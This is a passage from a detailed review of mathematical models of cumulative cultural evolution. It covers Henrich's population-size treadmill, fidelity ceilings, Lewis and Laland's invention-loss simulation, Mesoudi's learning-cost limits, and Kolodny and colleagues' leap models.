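Δz̄ = b[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

The threshold stays the same, but the skill changes more slowly. When α/β is 8, a pool of 4,000 learners gains 0.17β per generation at *b* = 0.2, instead of 0.87β.

However, this formula holds only if children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as those who copy the expert, nearly all improvements have to come from the fifth of learners who copy the expert, and the population would need roughly five times as many people, or about 8,400. Whether the skill improves would still depend on population size unless *b* is zero, so Henrich's mechanism can work even if most people learn from their parents, as long as some of them also seek out the best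 practitioner.

### From worse performance to simpler tools

Henrich's equation describes how well people perform a skill of fixed difficulty, not a change from complex tools to simple ones. To explain that change, he assumes that people give up a hard skill when they become too bad at it and rely on easier skills that the smaller pool of learners can sustain.

This works only if the population had skills close to the limit of what it could sustain. Andersson and Read imagine a population of 20,000 in which every skill is easy enough for 20 people to maintain. Cutting the population to 5,000 or doubling it to 40,000 would then have no effect.

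They also doubt that difficulty stays fixed while performance declines. A badly made bone point may be simpler, and so easier for the next generation to copy. As its α fell, the decline could stop before people gave up the tool, leaving them with a simpler version of it.

Vaesen and colleagues add that people can respond to a decline by practicing more. With 1,000 learners, reducing α by about 6 percent through practice is enough to stop the decline of a skill with a ratio of 8. For a skill that 4,000 learners could just sustain, a reduction of 16 percent makes up for losing three-quarters of the pool. Because of the logarithm, modest improvements in learning can offset large losses of people. The calculation assumes that extra practice leaves β unchanged, which may not be true.

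People may also have reasons to keep using a skill after they get worse at it. Vaesen and colleagues describe a community that loses some members to disease and then catches 90 fish a day with its nets instead of 100. It could switch to hand lines, but with fewer people to feed, it might keep using the nets. It could also store more food or trade for it. Likewise, a growing population need not choose more complex tools. Inuit hunters tied floats to their harpoons to tire a diving seal, but beyond some number, more floats would only make a harpoon harder to use.

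Researchers also mean different things by complexity. Henrich means how hard something is to copy, while archaeologists often count the parts of a tool. Andersson and Read give the example of stone beads from Khambhat in India, which are plain spheres but very hard to make. Counting parts would rank such a bead below almost any composite tool, even one a beginner could assemble.

### A ceiling set by fidelity

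In Henrich's model, a skill with more learners than the threshold improves forever, because α stays the same however skilled people become. Alex Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9*, which reproduces the model as a simulation, calls this unrealistic and suggests letting α rise with mean skill. If better skills are harder to learn, the losses grow until they cancel the gains.

Andersson (2013), in *Fidelity and the emergence of stable and cumulative sociotechnical systems*, studied how the limit depends on copying fidelity. He adapted the quasispecies model, which Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster developed in the 1970s for molecules and viruses that copy themselves with many errors. Such molecules and viruses can preserve only a limited amount of information, however strongly selection favors the best copies. In Andersson's version, a more complex skill has more places where copying errors can occur.

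If *q* is the fidelity of imitation, the greatest complexity that a population can maintain is −1/ln *q*. Selection raises complexity toward this maximum, and copying errors eliminate whatever exceeds it. The maximum is about 9.5 at *q* = 0.9, 19.5 at 0.95 and 99.5 at 0.99, so cutting the error rate to a tenth raises it about tenfold. If each unit of complexity is one step of a craft, a population can maintain the 14-step Fuegian arrow at 95 percent accuracy per step but not at 90 percent.

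Andersson describes fidelity as setting the "bandwidth" of cultural transmission, but he also found that cultural complexity could crash even when fidelity was high, especially in very small groups. He suggests that teaching helped to prevent such crashes by making errors rarer and less damaging.

*Fidelity and the Speed of the Treadmill* (Andersson and Törnberg, 2016) combines the fidelity ceiling with Henrich's mechanism. The "treadmill" is a common name for Henrich's model, in which a population has to keep producing improvements just to maintain its current level of skill. In the simulation, each person has a skill of some complexity, and learners' preference for teachers with more complex skills can range from none to nearly always choosing the best. Learners lose more when the skill they copy is more complex and less when they copy more faithfully.

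In Andersson and Törnberg's simulation, population size mattered in small groups but had little effect in larger ones. Quartering the population four times, from 5,120 to 20, lowered mean complexity only from about 21 to 17. In Henrich's equation, the same reduction would lower the highest sustainable α/β from 9.1 to 3.6. The results differ because copying losses in the simulation grow with complexity, so a larger population raises complexity only until those losses cancel the advantage of having more learners.

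Fidelity had a much stronger effect than population size. Raising the typical value of *q* from 0.9 to 0.975 increased complexity so much that it had hardly settled after 100 generations. Population size had little effect unless learners strongly preferred the best teachers. With a weak preference, a larger population only made complexity fluctuate less from one generation to the next.

These results depend on how copying losses grow with complexity, which nobody has measured for real crafts. Andersson and Törnberg also had no data on how fidelity varies between people, so they assumed it follows the distribution of IQ scores. But their simulation shows that population size and fidelity can both limit the same skill, and that adding people may help little once fidelity is the tighter limit.

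### Learning within small groups

Andersson and Read reject population size as the main cause of cultural complexity but accept that it may be one of several. They argue partly from data on real populations and partly from how foragers live. A foraging group has to look after itself, so nearly everyone who grows up in it masters the skills it relies on. Such groups contain dozens of people, not thousands, and if each group can maintain its skills alone, the size of the wider population matters little.

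Read had earlier criticized Henrich for plotting the threshold only for α/β ratios above 4, which makes the required populations look large. At a ratio of 4, about 31 learners are enough. Read also noted that a group of 20 should include, on average, one person in the top 5 percent, so even a small group has somebody worth copying. Without measurements of α and β, neither he nor Henrich can say which ratios are typical of foragers' crafts.

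Contact between groups may also spread skills less than the models assume. Andersson and Read argue that learning a sophisticated skill takes long, close contact with someone who has it, because part of the skill is experience that a teacher cannot put into words. A visitor may see a fine harpoon without learning how to make one. Andersson and Read therefore consider the migration in Powell and colleagues' model more realistic than models in which people learn across an entire network, as long as migrants stay and teach.

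They expect the size of these small residential groups to be the main demographic limit on foragers' skills. The same mechanism might explain why specialized crafts appear only in large societies. If 5,000 people all learned every craft from one another, they could sustain ratios up to 9.1 under Henrich's equation. If they divided evenly among 50 crafts, each craft would have only 100 learners and could sustain ratios up to 5.2. Specialists can partly make up for having fewer learners by spending more years on one craft, which reduces α.

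## What happens when technologies can be lost, modified and combined

Henrich's equation covers a single skill, and Strimling and colleagues' model covers many unrelated traits. Neither describes how one technology leads to another. People who have cord and a springy branch can make a bow, which they can then use to spin a stick and light a fire. A population that forgets how to make cord also loses whatever it might later have made with it.

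Researchers who modeled this process disagreed about whether it matters more how creative people are or how well they keep the technologies they already have.

### Why steady invention levels off

Historical records show that the number of poems, musical works or scientific discoveries can grow exponentially, or by a constant percentage per year. In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) modeled how this could happen. They concluded that cultural transmission alone cannot produce exponential growth, which occurs only if existing culture makes people more creative.

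A simple equation illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a population invents γ traits per generation and loses a share λ of the traits it already has. The number of traits, *x*, then changes in each generation by

Δx = γ − λx

If a population invents ten traits per generation and loses 5 percent of those it has, then at 100 traits it gains ten and loses five. At 200 traits it loses as many as it gains, and growth stops. This limit is the invention rate divided by the loss rate, γ/λ, so halving the loss rate doubles the limit to 400. Without any loss, the population would still add only ten traits per generation, so doubling from 100 traits would take ten generations and doubling from 1,000 would take a hundred.

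*Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing* applies an equation of this kind to early human hunters. Innovations arrive at random, more often where population density is higher, and culture is lost in proportion to how much there is. At a constant density, the modeled amount of culture fluctuates around a fixed level.

Now suppose that each existing trait also leads people to create δ new ones per generation, on average. The equation becomes

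Δx = γ + δx − λx

The outcome depends on whether δ is larger than λ.

| New traits per generation | Share lost per generation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 percent | levels off at 200 traits |
| 10 | none | grows by 10 traits per generation |
| 10, plus 3 for every 100 existing traits | 5 percent | levels off at 500 traits |
| 10, plus 7 for every 100 existing traits | 5 percent | keeps growing, eventually by about 2 percent per generation |

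In the last case, the number of traits eventually doubles about every 35 generations.

Culture might raise creativity partly because it gives people more things to combine. Ten traits make 45 possible pairs, and 20 traits make 190. If people tried a fixed share of all pairs in each generation, the number of traits would grow faster than exponentially. But people have limited time to try combinations, so the number of pairs they try may not rise as fast as the number that exist.

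### Traits that depend on other traits

The equation treats all traits alike and tracks only their total number. In 2011, Enquist, Ghirlanda and Kimmo Eriksson published a more general framework that tracks which traits a population has. Traits appear and disappear at random, but the chance of each gain or loss depends on the traits already present. For example, people who keep goats are more likely to invent cheese, and people who have matches are more likely to give up the fire drill.

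Traits can depend on one another in several ways. In stepwise modification, each improvement needs the one before it. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* takes an example from Enquist and his coauthors, the Four Color Conjecture, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Mathematicians produced a series of partial solutions, each improving on the last. If people can work only on the latest version, they have one starting point however long the history is, so the series grows one step at a time.

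Differentiation has a different effect because old versions stay in use. A baker can develop a sourdough and a flatbread from the same dough, and other bakers can then change each of those. Every new trait is another starting point, which the term δx in the equation represents. Combination adds more possibilities because each new trait can go with many of the old ones. The framework also covers systems of traits that help or hinder one another. Enquist and his coauthors found that the culture's speed of growth and diversity both depended on which of these relationships they assumed.

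### Lewis and Laland's simulation

Lewis and Laland used this framework to compare loss with the three ways of creating traits. Their model has ten seed traits, which are simple traits that people can invent from nothing. Each simulated population starts with two of them, picked at random, and goes through 5,000 events. Each event is a novel invention with probability r₁, a combination with probability r₂, a modification with probability r₃ or a loss with probability r₄. In the main simulations, the four probabilities add up to 1. Combining or modifying traits does not use up the originals.

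Two traits that share a seed cannot be combined. If a population has put an eraser on a pencil, it cannot join the result to anything else that contains an eraser. A composite trait can therefore contain at most ten seeds, and one that has all ten can become more complex only through modification. Real technologies can use the same component more than once, as a bicycle does with its wheels, but the rule keeps the simulation simple.

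Each trait also has a utility, a number for how useful it is. Seed traits start with a utility between 0.75 and 1. A combination gets the utility of its better component, plus a random amount that is as likely to be negative as positive and is typically around 0.1 in size. A modification changes the original's utility in the same way, so about half of all modifications make a trait worse.

Utility matters only when the population loses a trait. Each trait's chance of being the one lost is inversely proportional to its utility. Suppose a population has a sharp stone with a utility of 0.8, a pole with 0.95, and a spear made from both with 1.0. If the next event is a loss, the stone has a 38 percent chance of disappearing, the pole 32 percent and the spear 30 percent. Less useful traits tend to be lost first, but when utilities are this close, which trait is lost is mostly a matter of chance.

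Lewis and Laland varied the loss rate from 0.2 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 and divided the remaining probability among the other three events in the same steps, never setting any of them to zero. They simulated ten populations for each of the resulting 56 sets of probabilities and measured the number, complexity and usefulness of traits over the last 1,000 events. They also counted lineages, which are groups of traits made from the same seeds. They then used principal component analysis to combine all these measures into one score, which captured 67 percent of the variation in them.

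The loss rate had the strongest relationship with the score, explaining 75 percent of the variance by itself. The combination rate explained 30 percent and the modification rate 10 percent, while novel invention had no significant effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because Lewis and Laland tested each rate separately, and a population with a higher rate of one event necessarily has lower rates of others.

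Lewis and Laland also found a threshold in the loss rate. At rates above 0.5, some populations had periods with no traits. At 0.5, culture accumulated to a limited extent, and when the rate fell to 0.4, the number, complexity and usefulness of traits all jumped. At still lower rates, accumulation seemed inevitable, provided that people could combine or modify traits. They took this as strong support for Tomasello's argument.

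At 0.5, the population loses one trait for each one it creates, and at 0.4 it loses two for every three it creates. If people are no more creative than before, moving from 0.5 to 0.4 means cutting losses by a third. This may require only a small improvement in copying, because near the threshold for a trait's survival, slightly better copying makes the trait last far longer.

### How much the rules settle in advance

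If every creative event added a trait, the population would grow whenever losses made up less than half of all events, whatever else happened in the simulation. A threshold at 0.5 would then be plain arithmetic. But not every creative event can add a trait, because there are only ten seeds. Once a population has them all, novel invention has nothing left to contribute. From then on, only combination and modification add traits, so lasting growth should require

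r₂ + r₃ > r₄

This condition is an inference from the published rules. It assumes that novel invention has no effect when no seed is missing, and that people can nearly always find two traits with no seed in common to combine. The condition would be the same if the simulation instead picked a different event whenever novel invention was impossible.

In two sets of growth curves that Lewis and Laland plotted, both with a loss rate of 0.4, the number of traits keeps growing only in the set where the probabilities of combination and modification add up to more than the loss rate. In the first set, the probabilities are 0.1 for combination and 0.2 for modification, a sum of 0.3, and the number of traits levels off below about 80. In the second, they are 0.2 and 0.3, a sum of 0.5, and the number of traits climbs into the hundreds with no sign of leveling off.

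The population in the first case does not die out because it can reinvent any seed it loses. If each novel invention is one of the ten seeds, chosen at random, and adds nothing when the population already has that seed, gains and losses balance when about a third of the seeds are missing. The population has about 27 traits by then, according to a rough calculation that ignores utility.

The same condition accounts for the jump between 0.5 and 0.4. The table shows how many of the 56 sets of probabilities satisfy it.

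| Loss rate | Sets tested | Sets in which r₂ + r₃ exceeds r₄ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 20 |

At a loss rate of 0.5 or more, no population should be able to grow indefinitely. At 0.4, two-fifths of the sets allow it, and at 0.2 nearly all do. The few exceptions at low loss rates are populations where novel invention crowds out the other kinds of creativity.

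Much of the ranking of the four processes follows in the same way. Because the probabilities add up to 1, lowering the loss rate by 0.1 raises the creative rates by 0.1 in total. If the increase goes to combination or modification, the balance r₂ + r₃ − r₄ improves by 0.2. Raising combination by 0.1 has the same effect only if loss falls by 0.1; if modification falls instead, the balance does not change.

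Without running a simulation, one can calculate how much of the variation in this balance each rate would explain across the 56 sets.

| Rate | Variance explained in Lewis and Laland's score | Variance explained in r₂ + r₃ − r₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 75 percent | 76 percent |
| Combination | 30 percent | 27 percent |
| Modification | 10 percent | 27 percent |
| Novel invention | not significant | 3 percent |

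The close match for loss could be partly a coincidence, since the score measures complexity and usefulness as well as the number of traits. Still, the chosen probabilities would produce a large effect of loss even if only the balance of gains and losses mattered. The weak effect of modification is more informative because that balance does not predict it.

Lewis and Laland anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that when the probabilities must add up to 1, a lower loss rate means more creativity, so greater creativity might be the real cause. They therefore ran a second group of simulations in which the rates varied independently. Loss was again the most important factor, and the four strongest effects were either loss itself or interactions between loss and another factor.

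This answers the objection about creativity well. If only the balance mattered and all the rates varied over equal ranges, loss, combination and modification would have equally large effects. The second analysis therefore suggests that loss matters beyond its effect on the balance. The size of this additional effect is hard to judge because the ranking also depends on how widely each rate varied, and nobody knows how widely these rates vary among real species or societies.

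The second analysis also weakens their conclusion, stated in the abstract, that progress depends more on combination than on modification. When the rates of the two processes varied independently, modification had the larger effect, and the interaction between them was stronger than either alone. They explain that complex traits need both processes. A population that often combines traits but seldom modifies them runs short of refinements, while one that often modifies traits but seldom combines them runs short of composites.

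They also repeated the simulations with 20 seed traits and got similar results. This shows that the results don't depend on having exactly ten seeds, but it doesn't test whether a limited supply matters, because the condition for growth is the same with ten seeds, 20 or 1,000. The number of possible lineages does increase, from 1,023 with ten seeds to more than a million with 20. Only an unlimited supply would let novel invention keep adding traits, and growth would then require r₁ + r₂ + r₃ to exceed r₄.

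The finding that novel invention hardly matters therefore comes largely from the limit on seeds. Lewis and Laland mention a second reason, that nobody in their model can invent a complex and useful trait from scratch. They defend this assumption by saying that historians of technology have found little evidence of anyone doing so. The assumption seems fair for steam engines and pencils, but it builds the unimportance of the lone inventor into the simulation, so the results can't count as further evidence for it.

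Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, make a similar criticism of this whole type of model. In the models they surveyed, improvement comes only from adding traits, and loss is either harmful or neutral. Culture in these models therefore grows without limit if people create and adopt traits faster than they lose them. They point out that a society might do better by keeping its culture as it is or making it simpler.

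In their own model, one string of zeros and ones represents a society's culture and another represents the problems it faces. The better the strings match, the more effective the culture. If the problems are 0111 and the culture is 0110, the match is 75 percent, and one digit has to change to make it complete. Societies gain more resources from a good match, especially when the problems are complex. They spend those resources on changing both strings, which can get longer, shorter or stay the same length.

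Most of these societies ran out of resources and stopped changing. Unlimited growth was very rare and required culture and problems to adapt to each other, with enough randomness to keep them from settling into a fixed state. In Lewis and Laland's model, populations need no resources or effort to keep their traits. A population with a loss rate of 0.2 can have about 2,500 traits when gains and losses balance.

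### Why low loss can leave a population with poor variants

Populations with a higher composite score had more useful traits on average, and their best traits were much better than any seed, but their worst traits were worse. Lewis and Laland found this problem where modification was frequent and loss was rare. These populations had a great variety of traits, many of them not very useful, and never settled on a best way of doing anything.

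If modification has a probability of 0.6, loss 0.2, and the other two events 0.1 each, there are on average three modifications for every loss, and more than one of the three makes a trait worse. These errors can also build up. After 16 successive modifications, a trait's utility will typically have moved up or down by about 0.4, which is a large change for a trait whose utility started below 1.

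The population rarely loses its less useful traits. After 4,000 events it should have around 2,000 traits, and it will lose only about 200 in the remaining 1,000 events. An average trait has about a 9 percent chance of being lost in that time. A trait half as useful as the average is about twice as likely to be lost, so it will probably survive too.

Lewis and Laland suggest that this may help explain why people so often have harmful customs and beliefs. They attribute the problem to the lack of loss rather than to modification itself, because poor variants would do little damage if they soon disappeared. This result fits poorly with the image of a ratchet that holds only improvements, since a population that copies everything faithfully also preserves its mistakes.

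The simulation records only whether a trait exists somewhere in the population, not how many people use it. A bad bread recipe in one household counts as much as a good one in every bakery. If people can compare the recipes, nearly all of them may use the good one while the bad one survives in an old notebook. The accumulation of poor variants does the most harm when people cannot easily tell which variant is better, as may be true of medicines.

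Having many variants also has an advantage, because at intermediate loss rates modification protected lineages from disappearing. If each version of a tool has a 10 percent chance of disappearing over some period, a tool with one version is lost one time in ten. A tool with three versions is lost one time in a thousand, if the losses are independent. The number of lineages could therefore rise with the modification rate and fall with the rate of novel invention, even though only novel invention can start a new lineage.

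Loss has a more positive role in James Winters's model in *Is the cultural evolution of technology cumulative or combinatorial?* (2020), which simulates 100 people for 2,000 generations. Each person works on a problem, represented by a string of As and Bs, and looks for a solution string that matches it. A person can remember four solutions and has ten chances per generation to improve on them by changing one letter, recombining remembered solutions, or both. People then move on to a problem longer than their current solution. Their heirs inherit the problem, but some heirs lose all the solutions.

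When people could change only one letter at a time, perfect inheritance worked best, as Lewis and Laland would expect. Problems kept getting longer, though progress slowed. When people could also recombine solutions, they reached the longest problems if half the heirs lost their inheritance. With perfect inheritance, adding recombination made little difference, and people who could only recombine made no progress. If every heir lost everything, progress reached a ceiling. Winters concluded that low information loss is neither necessary nor sufficient once people can combine technologies.

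He argues that loss can help because people who inherit a good solution keep adjusting it, while those who have to start again may find a better approach. This is plausible, but the published curves show only single runs at three levels of loss. Also, an heir who loses every solution still knows which problem to work on, unlike someone who has never heard of the craft.

Winters also measures loss differently, as the chance that an heir inherits no solutions, whereas Lewis and Laland count only losses by the whole population. If many families have the same tool and half of all heirs fail to learn it, the tool can survive in the other families. Some loss of knowledge by individuals may therefore be useful even if the loss of a trait by everyone is harmful.

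### Whether creativity or fidelity comes first

The titles and abstracts of the 2008 and 2012 papers seem to contradict each other. Enquist and colleagues wrote in 2008 that creativity played a major role in the origin of human culture and its accumulation throughout history, while Lewis and Laland called high-fidelity transmission the key driver in 2012.

The two papers address different questions about the origin of culture. Enquist and colleagues asked how the capacity for culture could evolve. An ability to learn from others is useless if nobody knows anything worth learning, so natural selection cannot favor it in a population without culture. Greater creativity may therefore have come first, producing enough knowledge to make social learning worthwhile.

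Lewis and Laland's simulation cannot test this argument, because its populations begin with two traits and none of the creative rates is ever zero. Lewis and Laland examined what allows a population that already has some culture to accumulate more. A species could have become creative first and then had only a few simple traditions for a long time because it copied them badly.

*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) supports parts of both views. It argues that cumulative culture probably depends far more on how reliably people preserve information than on how efficiently they refine it. But in its model, one condition that favors the evolution of accurate social learning is that individuals learn a lot on their own. That resembles the 2008 argument, although learning alone is not quite the same as being creative.

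The papers also agree more than they appear to about exponential growth. In Lewis and Laland's simulation, a growing population adds traits at a steady rate per event, so the number of traits rises linearly with the number of events. They obtained exponential curves by assuming that the number of events per unit of time is a quarter of the number of traits. With r₂ + r₃ = 0.5 and r₄ = 0.4, the number of traits then grows by (0.5 − 0.4)/4, or 2.5 percent, per unit of time, once the population has all its seeds.

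This is the earlier growth equation, with δ equal to 0.125 and λ equal to 0.1. More culture leads to more creation, as Enquist and colleagues had said it must. Lewis and Laland added that if people mostly invent entirely new things and seldom combine or modify old ones, the number of traits levels off even when events become more frequent as culture grows.

Accounts differ on whether accumulation over human history came mainly from creating more traits or from losing fewer. In the growth equation, both have the same effect, because growth depends on the difference between the creation rate δ and the loss rate λ. A population that creates four traits per hundred in each generation and loses five stays at a fixed level. It can start growing by creating six or by losing only three, since either change makes creation exceed loss by one per hundred. But loss cannot fall below zero, so once a population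 loses very little, it can speed up growth only by creating more.

The factor that held back a particular species depends on how far each factor fell short of the level needed for growth. If animals invent readily but soon lose what they invent, as Tomasello believed, better copying would help them most. A species that copies well but rarely invents would gain more from creativity. *Beyond social learning* (2021) falls between the two papers, arguing that cumulative culture needs high-fidelity transmission but depends "just as critically" on flexible thinking and on how often learners interact.

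Settling the historical question would require knowing how fast past populations created and lost traits. Lewis and Laland had no such figures, and the 75 percent they found applies to the probabilities they chose to simulate. Their model strongly supports the idea that traits must last long enough for people to build on them. It is less informative about how long people need to learn those traits, since its populations can hold thousands of them without anyone spending time on learning.

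## Models in which learning time, memory or lost variety sets the limit

Real learners spend part of their lives learning what others already know, which Lewis and Laland's simulation leaves out. A physics student may understand every textbook perfectly and still be 25 before starting on anything new. If the amount to learn keeps growing, faithful copying alone cannot sustain a population's progress.

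### When learning takes up a whole life

Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, added this cost to Henrich's equation. In that equation, the typical learner's shortfall, α, is fixed. Mesoudi made the shortfall proportional to the skill that the previous generation had reached, because more complex knowledge takes longer to learn and leaves more room for error. The change in mean skill per generation becomes

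Δz̄ = −αz̄ + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill stops rising when the two terms cancel, which happens at

z_max = (β/α)(0.577 + ln N)

In Mesoudi's example, 100 people learn from one another, α is 0.2 and β is 0.05. Under Henrich's original equation, their skill would rise by about 0.06 every generation without limit. In the new version, skill levels off at about 1.3 and gets nearly 90 percent of the way there in ten generations. Halving α would double the ceiling. The population would have to grow from 100 to about 17,800 to have the same effect.

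Because α stands for both copying errors and the cost of learning, this equation cannot show which of them creates the ceiling. Mesoudi's second model can, because copying in it is always accurate but takes effort. Traits form a sequence, and nobody can learn one without first learning all those before it. Each person has a lifetime effort budget, L. Copying a trait costs c_s, and each attempt to invent one costs c_i, which is higher. People first copy what the previous generation knew, then spend any remaining effort on invention. The longest sequence they can reach is

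s_max = (L − c_i)/c_s

With 1,000 units available, if copying a trait takes 5 units and an attempt at invention takes 10, the limit is 198 traits. Copying them takes 990 units, which leaves enough for one attempt at invention. Halving the units needed to copy a trait would raise the limit to 396, and doubling the units available would raise it to 398. Reducing the units needed for invention would hardly raise the limit, which would be only 200 even if invention took none.

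About half of all attempts at invention fail in this model, so inventing a working trait takes roughly 20 units, compared with 5 for copying one. People who had to invent everything alone could reach about 50 traits in a lifetime. Copying raises that limit to about 200 but doesn't remove it, even though nobody makes copying errors.

Population size does not appear in the formula for s_max and matters only because each step in the sequence has 100 possible variants, few of them very good, and a larger population is more likely to find the best ones. Adding people stops helping at a population of about 100 if learners take the best variant of each trait from the whole previous generation, and at about 1,000 if they copy everything from the most knowledgeable person.

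Learners who copy the most knowledgeable person also reach a lower ceiling, because that person's knowledge usually includes some poor traits. Later traits build on these, and nobody in the model can go back and replace them. Mesoudi suggests that people might have copied Newton's alchemy and Darwin's mistaken theory of heredity because the two men were right about so much else.

#### Is there more to learn than there used to be?

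Mesoudi's best example is mathematics, which students learn in roughly the order in which people discovered it. British children learn arithmetic, which the Babylonians had by about 2000 BC, at five to seven. They learn algebra at 11 to 14 and calculus at 16 to 18. Students don't learn measure theory, which dates from around 1900, until a master's degree, and Mesoudi reports that master's students learn nothing more recent.

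He also cites the economist Benjamin Jones, who studied Nobel laureates and notable inventors. The age at which they were most likely to make their major contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. Over the same period, the age at which laureates received their doctorates rose by four years. Both increases fit the idea that researchers need longer to reach the frontier of knowledge, but they do not show that a ceiling is near.

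Knowledge can also become easier to learn. Students no longer need the Babylonians' base-60 numbers, and a good textbook can replace years of searching through papers. Mesoudi therefore tried a version of the model in which copying and invention take less effort as culture grows. Complexity then rises slowly, takes off and levels off again. Making invention easier brings the takeoff forward more than making copying easier does.

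The curve levels off only because he did not let either cost drop below one unit. With a budget of 1,000 units, this minimum allows 999 traits, compared with eight at the starting costs of 100 for copying and 200 for invention. He notes that if learning costs fell to zero, accumulation would continue without limit. The limit therefore depends on how low learning costs can fall, which he assumed and the model does not explain.

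He also says that a major limitation of the model is that it has only one line of traits, which everyone has to learn from the beginning. In a society with ten separate crafts, each could have its own 198 traits, so the population could know 1,980 without anyone learning more than a tenth of them. People can also use a calculator without knowing how to build one. Specialization and ready-made tools let a society know more than any member could learn, but anyone who wants to improve a craft must still learn its whole sequence.

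### When few traits are possible

In *The Driving Forces of Cultural Complexity*, Fogarty, Wakano and colleagues (2016) considered a limit on what people can think of. In their simulation, a person's culture is a list of *M* positions, one for each trait, with a 1 if the person has that trait and a 0 if not. *M* is the total number of traits anyone could ever have. Fogarty and colleagues call it the "imagination space" and treat it as a measure of cognitive ability.

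Each adult invents an average of one new trait per generation. Newborns choose one or more role models and copy each available trait with a set probability, 0.9 in the main runs. As the population grows, the number of traits first rises almost in proportion, then levels off at *M* because additional inventors have few traits left to discover.

In Strimling and colleagues' equation for independent traits, a limited supply of possible traits can almost cancel the effect of population size. If the supply were unlimited and each newborn copied one random adult, 25 people would have about 64 traits between them and 250 people would have about 640. If only 50 traits are possible, both populations end up with close to 50. With 500 possible traits, the larger population has several times as many traits as the smaller one.

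Fogarty and colleagues use this to suggest why studies of real societies disagree about whether population size matters. Population size should matter when *M* is large and the population is small, and much less when the population is large enough to find nearly everything its members can imagine. They also suggest that a small *M* could explain why early humans' stone tools hardly changed for long periods. But they acknowledge that the cognitive capacity of Neanderthals is difficult or impossible to assess. The suggestion is hard to test, since a small enough *M* could explain any period without change.

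They compare *M* to Mesoudi's effort budget, but that budget limits each person separately, so a population can get around it by dividing up the work. Specialization cannot get around *M*, because *M* restricts everyone to the same list. A limit on individual memory would work like the effort budget. If each person could remember only 50 traits, ten people with different interests could remember 500 between them.

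#### Growing and shrinking populations

Fogarty and colleagues also found that a population's history can matter as much as its size. They modeled a population that grew from 30 people to 530 and then shrank back to 30, a decline that took only about 14 generations at the rate they chose. When newborns copied one random adult, the population lost traits as it shrank. When newborns could pick up each trait from either of two adults and the copying probability was 0.7, the number of traits could keep rising while the population fell. Once it was back to 30 people, the population had far more traits than one that had always been that small.

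At a copying probability of 0.5, a shrinking population lost traits even with two role models. Enquist and colleagues' condition for a trait to survive is *pn* > 1, where *p* is the copying probability and *n* is the number of role models. With two role models, *pn* is 1.4 at a probability of 0.7, so rare traits tend to spread, but at 0.5 it is exactly 1 and they do not. Archaeologists comparing two groups of 30 people could therefore find very different toolkits if one group had recently been much larger.

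### Long waits, sudden bursts and crashes

In the models of Mesoudi and of Fogarty and colleagues, culture approaches its limit fairly smoothly. But the archaeological record often shows long periods of little change, short bursts of invention and occasional losses of many tools at once. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, asked whether a culture could produce this pattern on its own, without changes in climate or human intelligence.

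In this model, a "lucky leap" is a rare, novel invention, such as the first fishing net, and its probability does not depend on what people already know. Each leap makes 1 to 20 related tools possible, such as weights to sink the net. People can also combine the new tool with older ones. These follow-up inventions are usually at least ten times as likely as leaps.

The resulting number of tools rises in steps. Little changes until somebody makes a leap, and then people quickly invent most of the tools it makes possible. If people can combine tools, the steps get higher over time, because each new tool can be combined with more existing ones. The steps blur together if follow-up inventions are nearly as rare as leaps, and they can also be invisible on a graph that covers a very long period.

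The same structure also produces crashes. If a population forgets how to make nets, it also loses the weights and everything else that belongs with nets. People who still have nets soon reinvent a lost weight, but a population that has lost nets can regain them only through another lucky leap. More faithful copying would make such crashes rarer but would not shorten the wait for the next leap.

In the main version of the model, the crashes are worst when people lose a recent leap. This result depends on a debatable rule that a combination disappears only when people lose the newer of its two components, which leaves recent leaps with the most combinations attached to them. When Kolodny and colleagues tied each combination to both components, losing a recent leap no longer did more damage than losing an old one.

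#### Knowledge that few people have

A tool's chance of disappearing in this model is inversely proportional to the number of people who know it. If only ten people in a population of 100 understand medicinal plants, that knowledge is ten times as likely to disappear as something everyone knows. Kolodny and colleagues simulated 100 people, of whom ten knew every tool and the other 90 knew only half. This population had about as many tools as an undivided population of fewer than 75. When nearly all the tools were known only to the ten specialists, it had fewer than an undivided population of 50.

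They call the equivalent undivided number the effective cultural population size. It describes the population's whole set of tools, whereas Henrich's pool of learners describes a single skill. In this simulation, specialization only adds risk, because specialists don't invent or learn more than other people do. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, a later model of specialized guilds, also includes a benefit, which is that a population can have more tools in total when people's toolkits overlap less. Ten people who know the same 20 tools have 20 between them. If each knows a different 20, they have 200, but the population loses 20 tools whenever one of them dies.

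Kolodny and colleagues also simulated environmental changes that make some tools useless. If the environment rarely changes, people accumulate tools that suit it and lose a large share of them when it changes. If it changes often, they mainly keep tools that work in several environments, so each change does less damage. A large population offers limited protection against these losses because people have no reason to keep a tool that no longer works, however many of them know how to make it.

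#### Inventions that change the rates

A long period without change could mean that the next leap in invention has not happened yet, or that a population is losing tools as fast as it invents them. In the second case, the number of tools can rise only if the rate of invention or loss changes. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, proposed that culture itself can cause this change, because some inventions alter the conditions under which later ones appear and disappear.

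In the simple growth equation for steady invention and loss, a way of keeping records that halved the loss rate would double the number of traits at which a population settles. A population that had stopped accumulating traits would start again until it reached the new level, and would stay there until another invention lowered the loss rate.

With changes of this kind, the 2016 model produces rare, large bursts among smaller, more frequent ones without any outside cause. Outside causes are still possible, because a change in climate could alter the same rates and leave a similar pattern in the archaeological record.

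### When everyone copies the same thing

Population size has an especially strong effect in models of this type. *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, which uses the same processes of invention, finds that the number of tools rises with the square of population size when people make leaps and fill in the related toolkits. Twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and each tool is half as likely to disappear, so the population ends up with four times as many tools. When people combine tools, the number of tools rises with the fourth power of population size, so doubling the population multiplies the number of tools by 16.

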